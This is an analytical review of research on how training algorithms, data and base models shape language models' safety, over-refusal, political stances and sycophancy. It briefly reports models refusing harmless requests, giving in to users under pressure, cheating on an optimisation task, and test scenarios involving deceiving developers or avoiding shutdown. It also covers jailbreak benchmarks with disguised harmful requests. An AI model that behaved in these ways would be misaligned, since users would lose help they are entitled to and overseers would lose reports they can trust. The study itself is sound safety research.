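Algorithms applied to the same model produced failure rates within 1.8 points of each other, while the models' average failure rates after training ranged from about 3.5 to 17.3 percent. The starting model accounts for 99 percent of the variation among the 16 results. Llama 3 and Qwen 3 began with similar failure rates, but training lowered Llama 3's by 12 to 13 points and Qwen 3's by only 2 to 3, so the starting model's influence isn't limited to how safe it was before training. The starting models were finished assistants, so their developers' earlier safety training may explain as much of that influence as pretraining does.

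The choice of judge can also change the algorithms' ranking. Qin and colleagues had three language models score the responses to a multilingual test built from PKU-SafeRLHF. On Qwen 3, KTO had the lowest failure rate of the four algorithms according to GPT-4o and the highest according to GPT-5.5. On Llama 3, KTO had the lowest failure rate according to all three judges.

Llama 3's Swahili results are an exception to the general similarity between algorithms. Its failure rate on MultiJail was 69.5 percent before training, then 43.8 with KTO, 53.3 with DPO, 77.1 with SimPO and 77.5 with ORPO. Invalid responses probably don't explain these differences, since Qin and colleagues found them negligible outside the Qwen models. KTO also did best in Swahili on the PKU-SafeRLHF test, with a failure rate of 37.2 percent, compared with between 68 and 73 percent for the other three algorithms.

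As in the LLaMA-7B experiment, the algorithms differed widely on material absent from training, in this case a language. But KTO was the safest of the four this time, while in the LLaMA-7B experiment it was one of the weaker algorithms on unfamiliar requests. On Llama 2, the four algorithms scored within about 2 points of one another in Swahili. The choice of algorithm can therefore make a large difference on unfamiliar material, but the same algorithm doesn't consistently do best.

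KTO made Llama 3 safer but lowered its score on a multilingual version of the MMLU knowledge test from 48.2 to 33.8 percent. DPO lowered the score to 41.5 percent, and ORPO and SimPO lowered it to about 35. In Swahili, the KTO model scored 9.4 percent, below the 25 percent expected from guessing on four-option questions, so it had probably stopped giving answers in a usable form as well as losing knowledge. On the other three starting models, all four algorithms stayed within about a point of the original score.

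### Preference training from less safe checkpoints

The algorithm mattered much more in a comparison that started from models with less safety training. *Towards Bridging the Reward-Generation Gap in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2025) took versions of Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B built from the pretrained models and trained them on PKU-SafeRLHF pairs with either DPO or a modified version called POET. It then used Llama Guard 3 to evaluate the trained models' responses to 500 harmful instructions.

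| Algorithm | Mistral 7B, safe responses | Llama 3 8B, safe responses |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 45.2% | 78.3% |
| DPO with POET | 82.1% | 87.3% |

With ordinary DPO, the two models' safety scores were 33 points apart. POET raised Llama's score by 9 points and Mistral's by 37, reducing the gap to 5 points, so the measured effect of the algorithm would depend heavily on which model a researcher tested. The researchers' explanation for the improvement is that safe and unsafe responses usually differ in their opening words, where the model either refuses or starts to comply. The paper introduced POET, so its DPO baseline may have had less tuning. The safety score also doesn't measure how often the models refused harmless requests.

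### Three training methods on three pretrained models

In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) measured both kinds of error on newer base models. They trained Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 3 8B in three ways: with SFT, with SFT on responses that first reason about whether the request is safe, and with ORPO. WildJailbreak and StrongREJECT contain harmful requests, many of them disguised to get past a model's safeguards. XSTest tests for excessive refusal. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests that succeeded and the percentage of harmless requests that the model refused.

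| Base model | Training | WildJailbreak, complied | StrongREJECT, complied | XSTest, refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | None | 55.5 | 65.5 | 6.0 |
| | SFT | 47.8 | 34.3 | 59.6 |
| | SFT with reasoning | 45.3 | 6.7 | 42.8 |
| | ORPO | 21.8 | 1.2 | 34.4 |
| Gemma 2 9B | None | 59.1 | 72.1 | 0.4 |
| | SFT | 44.2 | 31.0 | 36.0 |
| | SFT with reasoning | 38.6 | 7.9 | 0.8 |
| | ORPO | 3.4 | 0.0 | 31.6 |
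| Qwen 3 8B | None | 51.2 | 33.3 | 17.2 |
| | SFT | 35.3 | 7.4 | 62.4 |
| | SFT with reasoning | 36.6 | 4.3 | 24.0 |
| | ORPO | 18.8 | 3.8 | 32.0 |

The training method appears to matter more than the base model. On the same base model, the best and worst methods differed by an average of 28 points on WildJailbreak, 23 on StrongREJECT and 33 on XSTest. With the same method, the best and worst base models differed by an average of 13, 11 and 24 points on those benchmarks.

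The methods were trained on different data. Both kinds of SFT used 16,000 ordinary prompts and 4,000 safety prompts. ORPO needs preference pairs, so Nguyen and colleagues gave it 11,179 prompts matched to BeaverTails, a safety dataset. ORPO was trained on nearly three times as many safety prompts, without the ordinary instructions that made up most of the SFT data. Its low compliance rates could come from this difference as much as from its loss function.

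SFT with and without reasoning used the same prompts. On WildJailbreak, adding reasoning changed compliance by less than 6 points on every base model, while the base models differed by 9 to 13 points under either kind of SFT. On StrongREJECT, reasoning lowered compliance by more than 20 points on Llama and Gemma. But the reasoning was part of the training responses, so this comparison also changes the data and doesn't isolate the effect of a loss function.

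Over-refusal complicates any ranking by safety. After ORPO, Gemma complied with 3.4 percent of WildJailbreak's harmful requests but refused 31.6 percent of XSTest's harmless questions. After SFT with reasoning, it complied with 38.6 percent of the harmful requests and refused only 0.8 percent of the harmless questions. For every base model, both errors were more common after ordinary SFT than after ORPO, so ORPO did more than make the models refuse everything more often.

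Small differences in these refusal rates aren't reliable. Nguyen and colleagues ran the same Gemma ORPO checkpoint twice under matched conditions, and 18 of 256 harmless prompts (7 percent) changed from refusal to compliance. That change is larger than the 4.4-point gap between Gemma's SFT and ORPO scores on XSTest.

### Safety lost during later training

Algorithms can also differ in how well they preserve a model's existing safety. In *Objective Matters*, Vennemeyer, Pandey and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned five instruct models on harmless tasks such as mathematics and legal questions. They compared six training objectives, including SFT, DPO, ORPO and SFT with a KL penalty, by measuring how often disguised harmful requests succeeded.

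After 25,000 tokens of training, the results grouped mainly by starting model. By 400,000 tokens, they had begun to group by objective. Harmful compliance rose fastest under SFT and DPO, and at the larger token budgets it was lowest under ORPO. Anyone who stopped the comparison early would therefore have concluded that the objective hardly mattered.

Averaged over all training lengths, the objective had a smaller effect. For Llama 3.1 8B Instruct trained on GSM8K, the success rate of harmful requests was 6.8 percent with ORPO, 8.5 with SFT, 9.1 with DPO and 11.5 with the KL penalty. On the other three tasks, all six objectives were within 1.6 points of one another, less than the uncertainty in a single score. Averaging can hide differences that appear only in longer training, but it also shows that the objective did not have a large effect at every length.

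The data were not fully equivalent either. Vennemeyer and colleagues included unsafe responses among the rejected ones for DPO and ORPO, which gave those algorithms information about safety that SFT did not receive. The paper's formula for DPO also omits the reference model, so its DPO results may not apply to the usual version.

ORPO succeeded here but did poorly on LLaMA-7B, possibly because it changed both models relatively little. Small changes would help preserve refusals in a safe model but leave an unsafe one complying. Vennemeyer and colleagues found that ORPO learned mathematics more slowly than the other objectives at small budgets. It also produced no measurable increase in agreement with statements expressing narcissistic, manipulative or psychopathic traits, while SFT and DPO did at the largest budgets. Janiak and colleagues also found that ORPO stayed closest to the SFT model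 in conciseness. Neither study tested this explanation directly. Doing so would require running the same algorithms from both a safe and an unsafe checkpoint and measuring how much each checkpoint changed.

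## Tracking a model's values through successive training stages

Comparing finished models can show that two training recipes led to different behaviour, but not when the difference appeared. Some researchers therefore test the same model repeatedly, from the base model through SFT and preference optimization. They find that SFT strongly shapes the positions a model takes on contested questions. Preference optimization on common datasets usually changes those positions less, but it can overturn them when the chosen and rejected responses express clearly different positions.

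### Measuring a stance

Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, trained four base models: Llama 3 at 3 and 8 billion parameters, and Qwen 3 at 4 and 8 billion. They saved checkpoints throughout training and tested them on 550 questions, 50 on each of 11 topics such as immigration, abortion and the death penalty. The questions came from PRISM, a collection of prompts written by people in 75 countries. Each question asked for a judgment, such as whether to stop immigration.

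Each checkpoint answered every question five times. For each response, GPT-4o estimated the probabilities that it supported the topic, opposed it or stayed neutral. An answer that argues against closing the borders counts as support because the topic is immigration. Averaging the probabilities over a topic $T$ gives three shares that sum to 1. If $v_t(T)_s$ is the share of stance $s$ at checkpoint $t$, the drift magnitude between checkpoints $t$ and $t'$ is

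$$M_s(t,t') = v_{t'}(T)_s - v_t(T)_s$$

A drift magnitude of 0.38 for the neutral stance means that its share rose by 38 percentage points. Drift time measures how early the change happened:

$$\text{drift time} = \frac{\text{steps until the share is close to its highest or lowest value}}{\text{total steps in the training stage}}$$

"Close" means within the 95 percent confidence interval of that extreme value. A drift time of 0.1 means that the share came close to that value in the first tenth of the stage.

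The labels don't depend much on the judge. Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed with GPT-4o on 93 percent of 25,000 responses. But some topics are ambiguous. When Bhatia and colleagues trained a Llama model to prefer responses opposing racism, the share of responses labelled "support" on that topic rose by 18 points. GPT-4o may have counted support for racial equality as support for the topic.

### Large, early changes during SFT

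Bhatia and colleagues ran SFT on each base model twice, once with WildChat and once with Alpaca. WildChat contains real conversations between users and GPT-3.5, an OpenAI assistant. Alpaca contains short tasks and answers that an earlier OpenAI model generated. The table shows the change in each share in percentage points, averaged over the 11 topics and calculated from the published results.

| Base model | WildChat, support | WildChat, neutral | Alpaca, support | Alpaca, neutral |
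|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 3B | −17 | +41 | +8 | +2 |
| Llama 3 8B | −19 | +41 | +8 | +3 |
| Qwen 3 4B | −18 | +34 | +7 | +2 |
| Qwen 3 8B | −20 | +30 | +3 | −2 |

WildChat made every model much more neutral, probably because GPT-3.5 often declined to take sides. On abortion, it raised Llama 3 3B's neutral share by 73 points. Alpaca moved the models only slightly toward support on average. The effect of SFT on values depended heavily on the dataset, although neither dataset's creators meant to teach political or moral views.

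For example, the base Qwen 3 4B model argued against stopping immigration, citing its cultural and economic benefits. After SFT on WildChat, it answered that it had no personal opinions and listed arguments for both sides. After SFT on Alpaca, it argued against stopping immigration again.

Most of the changes on WildChat had a drift time of 0.09, the first of about eleven saved checkpoints, so they may have happened even earlier. That checkpoint came after about 64,000 conversations on WildChat and 12,800 examples on Alpaca. The Alpaca figure is within the range that gave most of SFT's benefit to helpfulness in Gorbatovski and colleagues' experiment. Training on Alpaca lasted more than twice as many steps as the models needed to change on WildChat, so its smaller size doesn't explain its weaker effect. The exact drift times are less reliable, because the tables give identical values for the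 two Llama models throughout, which suggests a copying error.

### Smaller changes on standard preference data

The researchers then trained the SFT models with PPO, DPO and SimPO on UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF, and concluded that preference optimization caused "minimal to no value drift". This conclusion fits some of their results better than others. For instance, when Llama 3 3B was trained on UltraFeedback, no algorithm moved any of its shares on abortion by more than 13 points, far less than SFT had.

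On climate change, however, SimPO raised the support share by 27 points and lowered the neutral share by 24. SFT on WildChat had raised the neutral share by 25 points, so SimPO nearly reversed that increase. PPO lowered the neutral share by 18 points. The text describes DPO as causing slightly more change than the other two algorithms, but in the published table SimPO caused the largest shift on two of the three topics.

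Bhatia and colleagues attribute the generally small changes to a narrow value gap, meaning a small difference in stance between a dataset's chosen and rejected responses. They found that the two responses in a pair from UltraFeedback or HH-RLHF often differ in style or tone but take similar positions.

SFT moves a model toward the mix of stances in its training data, whereas DPO responds only to differences between the chosen and rejected responses. If half of the chosen responses and half of the rejected ones support immigration, the preference data doesn't push the model to support it more or less often.

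### Pairs that disagree about values

To test this explanation, the researchers built a dataset with a wide value gap. They took 9,453 UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF prompts related to the 11 topics and had Qwen 2.5 72B write two responses to each, one supporting a given value and one opposing it. They made one version of the dataset in which the supporting response was always the chosen one, and another with the labels swapped.

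The following table compares the change in Llama 3 3B's support share after training on UltraFeedback with the change after training on the new pairs that favoured support. Every training run started from the WildChat SFT model.

| Topic | PPO, UltraFeedback | PPO, new pairs | DPO, UltraFeedback | DPO, new pairs | SimPO, UltraFeedback | SimPO, new pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion | +5 | −1 | +7 | +84 | +11 | +43 |
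| Immigration | +11 | 0 | +2 | +53 | +18 | +15 |
| Climate change | +20 | +5 | +1 | +44 | +27 | +24 |

DPO's results are strong evidence for the value-gap explanation. SimPO's results are evidence for it only on abortion, and PPO changed the support share more on the ordinary dataset than on the one designed to change it. UltraFeedback has over six times as many pairs, so longer training may explain some of this. But a narrow value gap can't be the only reason PPO had little effect.

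Averaging over all 11 topics makes the algorithms easier to compare. The next table shows the average change in the share of the stance that the new pairs favoured on each topic.

| Starting model | Favoured stance | PPO | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 3B, WildChat | support | 0 | +42 | +17 |
| Llama 3 3B, WildChat | oppose | +5 | +49 | +1 |
| Qwen 3 4B, WildChat | support | −2 | +44 | +15 |
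| Qwen 3 4B, WildChat | oppose | +1 | +23 | 0 |
| Alpaca start | support | +5 | +11 | +2 |
| Alpaca start | oppose | +36 | +27 | +2 |

Bhatia and colleagues conclude that PPO largely preserves the values from SFT, that SimPO changes them modestly, and that DPO mainly amplifies stances the model already favours. The results from the WildChat models support the first two conclusions, but DPO's effects are less consistent. It moved Qwen further toward support than toward opposition, as they describe, but moved Llama slightly further toward opposition. On abortion, it raised Llama's oppose share by 90 points, reversing the stance that SFT had established.

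The Alpaca results contradict the conclusion about PPO. When the pairs favoured opposition, PPO moved the model further than DPO did, and by as much as 54 points on economic and social policy. The published tables give identical drift magnitudes for Llama and Qwen from this starting point, so one set is probably a copying error. Even if only one of the two models behaved this way, PPO doesn't always preserve the values from SFT.

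### Why PPO moved so little from WildChat

The researchers attribute PPO's small changes to its KL penalty. They varied the penalty's coefficient, beta, and found that a smaller penalty allowed larger changes, so beta explains part of the result. But in the main experiment, beta was 0.05 for PPO and 0.1 for DPO. Beta plays the same role in the objective the two methods share, so it alone does not explain why PPO stayed closer to its starting point than DPO.

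One-sided labels may have contributed. Every new pair on a topic favoured the same stance, and such labels weaken beta's regularizing effect more in DPO than in PPO.

Another likely cause is the learning rate, which was 1e-5 for DPO, twenty times the 5e-7 used for PPO and SimPO. This could account for much of DPO's larger effect and for SimPO's small one. Bhatia and colleagues suggest that SimPO's margin, gamma, limits its changes, but varying gamma made little difference.

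The starting model also matters, since PPO shifted values much more when it started from the Alpaca model, with the same listed settings. PPO can only reinforce responses that the model writes. DPO later lowered Llama's neutral share on abortion by 86 percentage points, so that share must have been at least 86 percent after SFT on WildChat. With so few responses taking a side, the reward model could rarely favour one side over the other. The Alpaca model took sides more often, so PPO had more of these responses to reinforce.

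*Value Drifts* incorrectly states that a smaller beta keeps a DPO model closer to the reference model. In the standard account, a smaller beta weakens the KL penalty and so lets the model move further from the reference model. The paper describes beta this way for PPO.

Bhatia and colleagues support their account of DPO with an experiment whose measurements could be right even though the account is wrong. DPO's initial gradient is proportional to beta, so a small beta can make the first updates smaller. A short training run might then end before the model has moved far. However, optimizers such as Adam rescale gradients and largely remove this effect.

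Their explanation of amplification has a similar problem. They argue that DPO's gradient is strongest when the SFT model already gives the preferred response a high probability, but DPO gives every pair the same weight at the first step. The ideal model suggests a simpler explanation. The same training signal can make a fairly common stance dominant while leaving a rare one in the minority. For example, if training multiplies the odds of a stance by 58, the factor for a 60 percent preference at a beta of 0.1, a stance with a 20 percent share rises to 94 percent, while one with a 1 percent share rises to only 37 percent.

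### Undoing a learned preference

In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested more directly whether later training can change views learned during SFT. They used survey questions that majorities of two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, answered differently. They used SFT to create eleven versions of Llama 3.1 8B, ranging from one that almost always matched the Republican answer to one that almost always matched the Democratic answer. They then trained each version again on different mixtures of the two groups' answers.

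A second round of SFT could remove the preference from all eleven versions when each group supplied 40 to 60 percent of the answers. DPO on an evenly balanced mixture left the models close to where they had started. It brought a strongly partisan model back to the middle only when a clear majority of the answers came from the opposing group. This is expected from the losses, because balanced preference data have no overall value gap.

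For some training sequences that included GRPO, no mixture could restore balance. Liu and colleagues point out that GRPO's training signal weakens when most of a model's sampled answers agree. PPO probably had a small effect on the WildChat models for a similar reason.

They also trained three base models on different data mixtures to see whether the models exaggerated the imbalance in their data. Every training sequence produced some exaggeration on questions the training data covered. The exaggeration was weakest when GRPO came last and stronger after SFT alone or when DPO came last. The training sequence affected the amount of exaggeration more than the base model did, which is the reverse of the usual ordering.

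### Stable averages can hide changes

An average over 50 questions can stay the same even if the answers to individual questions change. *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (Huang and Cai, 2026) measures both. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to give in to a user's opinion or objection when the user offers no new evidence. Huang and Cai followed 30 series of models through 741 checkpoints, 504 of them from pretraining. They gave each checkpoint short moral scenarios and a verdict the assistant had supposedly already reached. They then measured how much more often the checkpoint abandoned the verdict when the user disagreed than when the user made a neutral remark.

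Most series already showed sycophancy before SFT. In OLMo 3 7B, disagreement raised the probability of abandoning the verdict by 24 points at the end of the first pretraining stage. Only 2,000 steps into the next stage, when the data began to include instructions, disagreement raised it by 59 points. In Apertus 8B, sycophancy rose mainly during SFT, from 10 to 27 points. The median absolute change from base model to released assistant was 11 points.

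Later training mostly determined which questions an assistant gave in on under pressure. Huang and Cai tried to predict this pattern from earlier checkpoints, after accounting for how each checkpoint answered without pressure. For the Instruct version of OLMo 3 7B, using the SFT checkpoint removed 53 percent of the remaining prediction error, and using the DPO checkpoint removed 92 percent. For the Think version, which is trained separately for reasoning, using the SFT checkpoint already removed 89 percent. Preference optimization can therefore change which questions a model is vulnerable on, even if its average behaviour changes little. Bhatia and colleagues' topic averages could miss such changes.

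### SFT and later training in Gemini

Google DeepMind has found a similar result in much larger models. *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties*, a short 2026 research update, describes running SFT on the pretrained versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash with Gemini's own SFT data. The researchers compared these models with the released versions, which had also gone through later training such as reinforcement learning.

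The tests covered several kinds of behaviour:

- how the models resolved dilemmas in which one option was misaligned, and whether they appeared to recognise that they were being tested
- how often they answered harmful requests unsafely or refused harmless ones that looked harmful
- how often they cheated when asked to make an algorithm run faster
- how they responded to 50,000 anonymised prompts from users.

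The SFT-only and released models had "remarkably similar" results across the tests. The post charts these results but gives no exact figures in the text. It attributes most of Gemini's safety-relevant behaviour to pretraining and SFT together, and cautions that this may not apply to other model families or future versions of Gemini.

This agrees with Bhatia and colleagues' finding that training after SFT often changes little. But Google DeepMind compared only the end of SFT with the released model, so behaviour could have changed and reverted in between. One reader suggested that Google's later safety training might be ineffective, in which case another developer's could have a larger effect. The comparison can't show whether the small effect is a general limit of reinforcement learning or a feature of Google's training.

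A behaviour found after SFT may still be hard to remove. A follow-up, Google DeepMind's *Why Do Naive SFT Filters for Safety Properties Fail?*, reports that deleting SFT examples that show an undesirable trait often works surprisingly poorly. The trait may depend on less obvious features of the data, or come partly from pretraining.

### What the base model already contained

Researchers who track a model from the start of SFT can't separate what SFT taught it from what the base model could already do. Suppose a base model can write both partisan arguments and neutral summaries, and SFT makes the summaries more common. The share of neutral responses rises just as it would if the model had learned neutrality from scratch. Bhatia and colleagues deliberately left pretraining out of their study. Readers of the Google DeepMind post asked how the pretrained models had scored before SFT. Those scores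 would at least have shown how much SFT changed.

Even that score would be hard to interpret. Base models don't reliably answer questions, so Bhatia and colleagues added the word "Response:" to their prompts to encourage an answer. Some of the change during SFT could come from the model learning to answer as an assistant. A base model may also have learned a view that rarely appears in its output when it is prompted this way.

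A model whose values match those in its SFT data may not have learned them there. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (2025) found a correlation of 0.96 between the political stances in one SFT dataset and those of the model trained on it, and of 0.93 between the DPO data and the resulting model. But the pretraining datasets leaned the same way on the policy issues studied, so the model could have learned its stances in either pretraining or post-training.

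The SFT data can also carry the effects of another model's preference training. OpenAI had trained GPT-3.5 on human preferences before WildChat's users talked to it, so the neutrality that Llama and Qwen learned through SFT may have come partly from that training. Liu and colleagues found that one model's views could pass to another through training data with no explicit opinion questions. To isolate the effect of pretraining, researchers would have to vary the pretraining text and keep all later training the same, as Lu and colleagues did when they studied refusals.

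## What the ordering of effects implies about the source of alignment

In most of these experiments, changing the algorithm altered an assistant less than changing the data or the starting model. It is tempting to conclude that an assistant's good behaviour comes mainly from its data or its base model. Written out, the argument has three premises:

1. If the starting model and data stay the same, the choice of algorithm makes little difference.
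2. If the algorithm stays the same, the choice of data or starting model makes a large difference.
3. Behaviour comes mainly from whichever factor makes the largest difference.

The claim about algorithms holds for helpfulness on familiar prompts, but not for safety on unfamiliar requests, where Janiak and colleagues found a 50-point spread. The claim about data and starting models holds in most of the crossed experiments, though Meng and colleagues' two pretrained models were an exception. The last premise is the weakest because it depends on treating a comparison among the options researchers happened to try as a measure of where the behaviour came from.

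### Why algorithms can agree and still matter

A small spread between algorithms shows that they are interchangeable, but each may still improve the model substantially. In Gorbatovski and colleagues' summarization test, seven of the eight losses finished within 2.4 points of one another, and each of the seven raised the SFT checkpoint's win rate by more than 54 points. Spreads and variance shares don't measure this shared gain because they compare the algorithms only with one another.

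To measure what preference optimization contributes, researchers need to include a model trained without it. Its effect depends on the behaviour being measured. Preference optimization greatly improved chat win rates, contributed little to the safety of Google DeepMind's Gemini models, and was harmful when Ivison and colleagues trained on Chatbot Arena votes.

The algorithms also produce similar results for reasons unrelated to the source of good behaviour. PPO and DPO share an optimum under the Bradley-Terry model, and DPO, IPO and KTO all start by moving a model in the same direction. Several algorithms fitting the same preference pairs toward similar targets would produce similar assistants whether the pairs or pretraining supplied everything good about them. Similar results are about equally likely in both cases, so they are poor evidence for one source over the other.

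### Variance and causes

Biologists had a similar dispute about genes and environment. In *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes* (2006, first published in 1974), the geneticist Richard Lewontin criticised how his colleagues used analysis of variance, the calculation that also produces variance shares. Heritability is the share of the variation in a trait that is associated with genetic differences. A trait can have a heritability of 100 percent in one population and still change completely when the environment does. Lewontin pointed out that otherwise nobody could treat an inherited disorder of metabolism. Some researchers had wrongly taken high heritability to mean that changing the environment would achieve little.

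His broader objection is that causes that work only in combination have no separate amounts to compare. If two men each lay bricks, we can measure each man's share of the wall by counting his bricks. But if one mixes the mortar and the other lays the bricks, we can't find their shares by comparing the volumes of mortar and brick.

The same problem can arise in training. In an invented example, a model refuses harmful requests reliably only if its pretraining text contained refusals and its preference pairs reward them. The table shows the share of harmful requests each model refuses.

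| Pretraining text | Ordinary preference pairs | Safety preference pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Without refusals | 10% | 10% |
| With refusals | 10% | 90% |

Suppose also that DPO and KTO both give exactly these results, and that every model refuses 10 percent of requests before preference optimization. The pretraining text, the preference pairs and their interaction then each account for a third of the variation, and the algorithm accounts for none. But without some algorithm to train it on the pairs, every model would still refuse only 10 percent of requests. The 80-point improvement requires the text, the pairs and an algorithm together, so the third of the variation due to interaction can't be attributed to any one of them.

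The shares also depend on which rows and columns a research team includes, even when the causes are the same and the arithmetic is correct. A team that uses only the safety pairs will compare 10 percent with 90 percent and attribute all of the variation to pretraining. A team that starts only from the model whose pretraining included refusals will attribute all of it to the preference pairs.

A factor's share of the variance is not the amount of variation that would disappear if the factor stopped varying. Lewontin found published work on heritability that confused the two. In the invented example, the variance of the refusal rates is 1,200 across the whole table, but it would rise to 1,600 if everyone adopted the safety pairs.

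Real comparisons are just as sensitive to what they include. Including Chatbot Arena affected the results for safety scores in Ivison and colleagues' comparison, and including the instruct checkpoints affected the results for win rates in Meng and colleagues' comparison. Adding a very small model to a mathematics comparison would likewise inflate the share attributed to the starting model.

Lewontin preferred to use the norm of reaction instead, a table of the outcome for every combination of genotype and environment. He accepted that variance shares reflect causes in one case, when effects add up. If switching datasets always added the same number of points, whatever the algorithm and starting model, it wouldn't matter which algorithms and models a team had sampled. Ivison and colleagues' overall averages come close to this, with an interaction share of 1 percent. However, Lewontin warned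 that an interaction can look small over a narrow range of conditions and be large over a wider one.

In the refusal experiment by Lu and colleagues, matched copies of a model lost different amounts of refusal under the same DPO training, a clear case of an interaction that ordinary tests would miss. The protection from late safety text didn't depend simply on how much refusal language the text contained. The copy trained on documents about norms and AI conduct was trained on more explicit refusals than the copy trained on safety critiques, but it gained no consistent protection.

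Taylor (2006), in *"The Analysis of Variance and the Analysis of Causes" Revisited*, complained that Lewontin's examples don't clearly separate effects from measurable factors. Comparisons of training data have this problem too. The effect of UltraFeedback is the difference in scores between models trained on it and models trained on other data. This difference doesn't identify which property of UltraFeedback matters, such as its prompts, the models that wrote its responses or the way it combines ratings.

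"Starting model" is an even broader label. Much of the difference between starting models is in capability, and a more capable model isn't necessarily better aligned. In Jin and colleagues' experiment, for example, the Qwen models had a better command of Chinese. Safety scores avoid part of this problem, but the starting models in Qin and colleagues' safety comparison were finished assistants, so "starting model" there also includes the developers' own SFT and preference training.

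### Does later training only select what pretraining supplied?

Three accounts of the source of good behaviour remain possible. It could come from pretraining, with later training only bringing it out. It could come from the SFT and preference data. Or the algorithm could matter mainly in situations that the data cover poorly.

*LIMA* (2023) introduced the best-known version of the pretraining account, the superficial alignment hypothesis. It holds that a model learns nearly all its knowledge and capabilities in pretraining, and that alignment teaches it which style and format to use with people. If so, a small number of examples should be enough to align a model, so the researchers collected 1,000 prompts with responses in the style of a helpful assistant. *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (2023) went further and changed no weights. With a prompt containing a few restyled examples, the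 base version of Mistral 7B scored 4.63 on the researchers' evaluation, compared with 4.44 for the official instruct version.

Changing a model's style can also improve the content of its answers. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) describes adding only the "superficial" part of an aligned model's training to a base model. The base model then tended to begin its answers with phrases such as "To find" and to work in ordered steps, which made the answers more coherent and more often correct.

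Later work showed that the early evidence relied too much on tests that reward style. In *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024) trained one copy of Llama 3 8B on *LIMA*'s 1,000 general examples and another on 1,000 mathematics examples. The general copy solved 14.7 percent of GSM8K's problems, and the mathematics copy solved 46.5 percent. But when GPT-4o compared their responses to the same problems, it preferred the general copy's 84.4 percent of the time and the mathematics copy's 0.24 percent, so a study that reported only win rates would have favored the less accurate model.

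Raghavendra and colleagues also sorted the models' mistakes into formatting errors and reasoning errors. Most of the improvement in formatting came from the first 100 examples, but reasoning errors kept falling with more examples. Across several tasks and model families, accuracy rose with the number of examples according to a power law. They concluded that the hypothesis is at best an oversimplification.

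Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, replied that the hypothesis had never been precise enough to test. They define the complexity of a task $T$, given a pretrained model $\theta$, as

$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta) = \min_{P}\,\{\mathrm{len}(P) : \mathrm{score}_T(P_\theta) \ge \delta\}$$

This is the length of the shortest program $P$ that scores at least $\delta$ when it can use the model. The program might contain a prompt, compressed training examples or changes to the model's weights. In these terms, the hypothesis is that many tasks that need a very long program without a pretrained model need only a short one with it. Raghavendra and colleagues' steady gains are compatible with the hypothesis, because a higher target score can require a longer program.

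Some of the programs were very short. One of 4,358 bits, about the size of a paragraph, raised OLMo 3 32B's score on GSM8K to 72.2 percent, while the pretrained models scored at most 29.6 percent without help. Pretraining was essential, since the best GSM8K score the researchers could get from OLMo 3 7B was 1.1 percent with random weights and 67.6 percent after pretraining.

Later training mainly made good performance easier to reach. The pretrained SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model, needed a program of about 6 gigabytes to reach its best GSM8K score. After post-training, programs longer than about 10,000 bits added little. The developers had included GSM8K's training problems in the post-training data, which could explain part of the change. The program lengths are upper limits, since shorter programs may exist.

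Vergara-Browne and colleagues measured mathematics, translation and instruction following, and they write "adapted" instead of "aligned" to avoid confusion with AI safety research. The distinction matters because a very short program can greatly affect safety. A few hundred bytes can hold an instruction to refuse dangerous requests or to help with them, so if a pretrained model can act as either a careful assistant or a reckless one, choosing between them takes very little information.

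The pretraining account fits several results. Gorbatovski and colleagues got nearly all of the final helpfulness from a tenth of the SFT conversations, and Huang and Cai found sycophancy in most series of models before SFT. The account fits less well with Bhatia and colleagues' finding that the same base model became neutral on contested questions after training on WildChat but not after training on Alpaca. Even if, as a defender could reply, the base model contained both a neutral and a non-neutral character and each dataset selected one, the dataset still determined the assistant's values, and pretraining only made them available.

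### What the SFT and preference data explain

If the SFT and preference data supply an assistant's behaviour, WildChat and Alpaca should have different effects because they contain different answers, and they do. Bhatia and colleagues sampled the examples most relevant to their test questions and classified 72.3 percent of WildChat's as neutral and 67 percent of Alpaca's as supportive. On average, the models moved toward the most common position in their dataset.

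This account also explains why Chatbot Arena votes made models less safe and why relabelling the harmful examples reversed much of that effect. It fits Google DeepMind's finding that Gemini's safety-related behaviour was already in place after SFT, although that comparison can't separate the effects of SFT from those of pretraining.

When models with the same later training behave differently, that training can't explain the difference. Two research groups have deliberately changed the pretraining text and then trained all their models in almost the same way. Their experiments tell us more about the source of alignment than any ranking of effects, because they change the suspected source directly.

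In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) trained 1.7-billion-parameter models. They scored web pages for harmfulness, rewrote some of the harmful ones to explain the context and risks, and turned the worst into dialogues where an assistant refuses a request. They also generated articles explaining why certain conduct is wrong. All the models then went through SFT on ordinary conversations and safety examples, and almost none of the harmful requests in the test succeeded afterward.

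At that point the models looked equally safe. The researchers then trained them on GSM8K math problems, which have nothing to do with safety, and repeated the test.

| Pretraining data | Harmful requests that succeeded after mathematics training |
|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 38.8% |
| Only the safest web text | 43.8% |
| Safest text and rewritten harmful text | 33.6% |
| The same, with refusals | 25.1% |
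| The same, with refusals and moral education | 20.0% |

Tagging harmful passages with a warning during pretraining, then using the tag to steer the finished model away from risky continuations, reduced the rate to 8.4 percent. Removing harmful text without replacing it gave a worse result than leaving it in. Maini and colleagues suggest that a model doesn't learn how to respond to harmful material if it has never seen any.

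In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether pretraining text about AI influences how a model behaves as an AI. They pretrained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens, changing only the material about AI systems. They removed most of that material for one model. For two others, they added synthetic documents, about 1 percent of the total, in which AI systems behaved badly (for one model) or well (for the other) in high-stakes situations. Each test question described such a situation and offered two actions, one of them misaligned, such as deceiving the developers or avoiding shutdown. They generated the documents from one set of questions and kept a second set for testing only.

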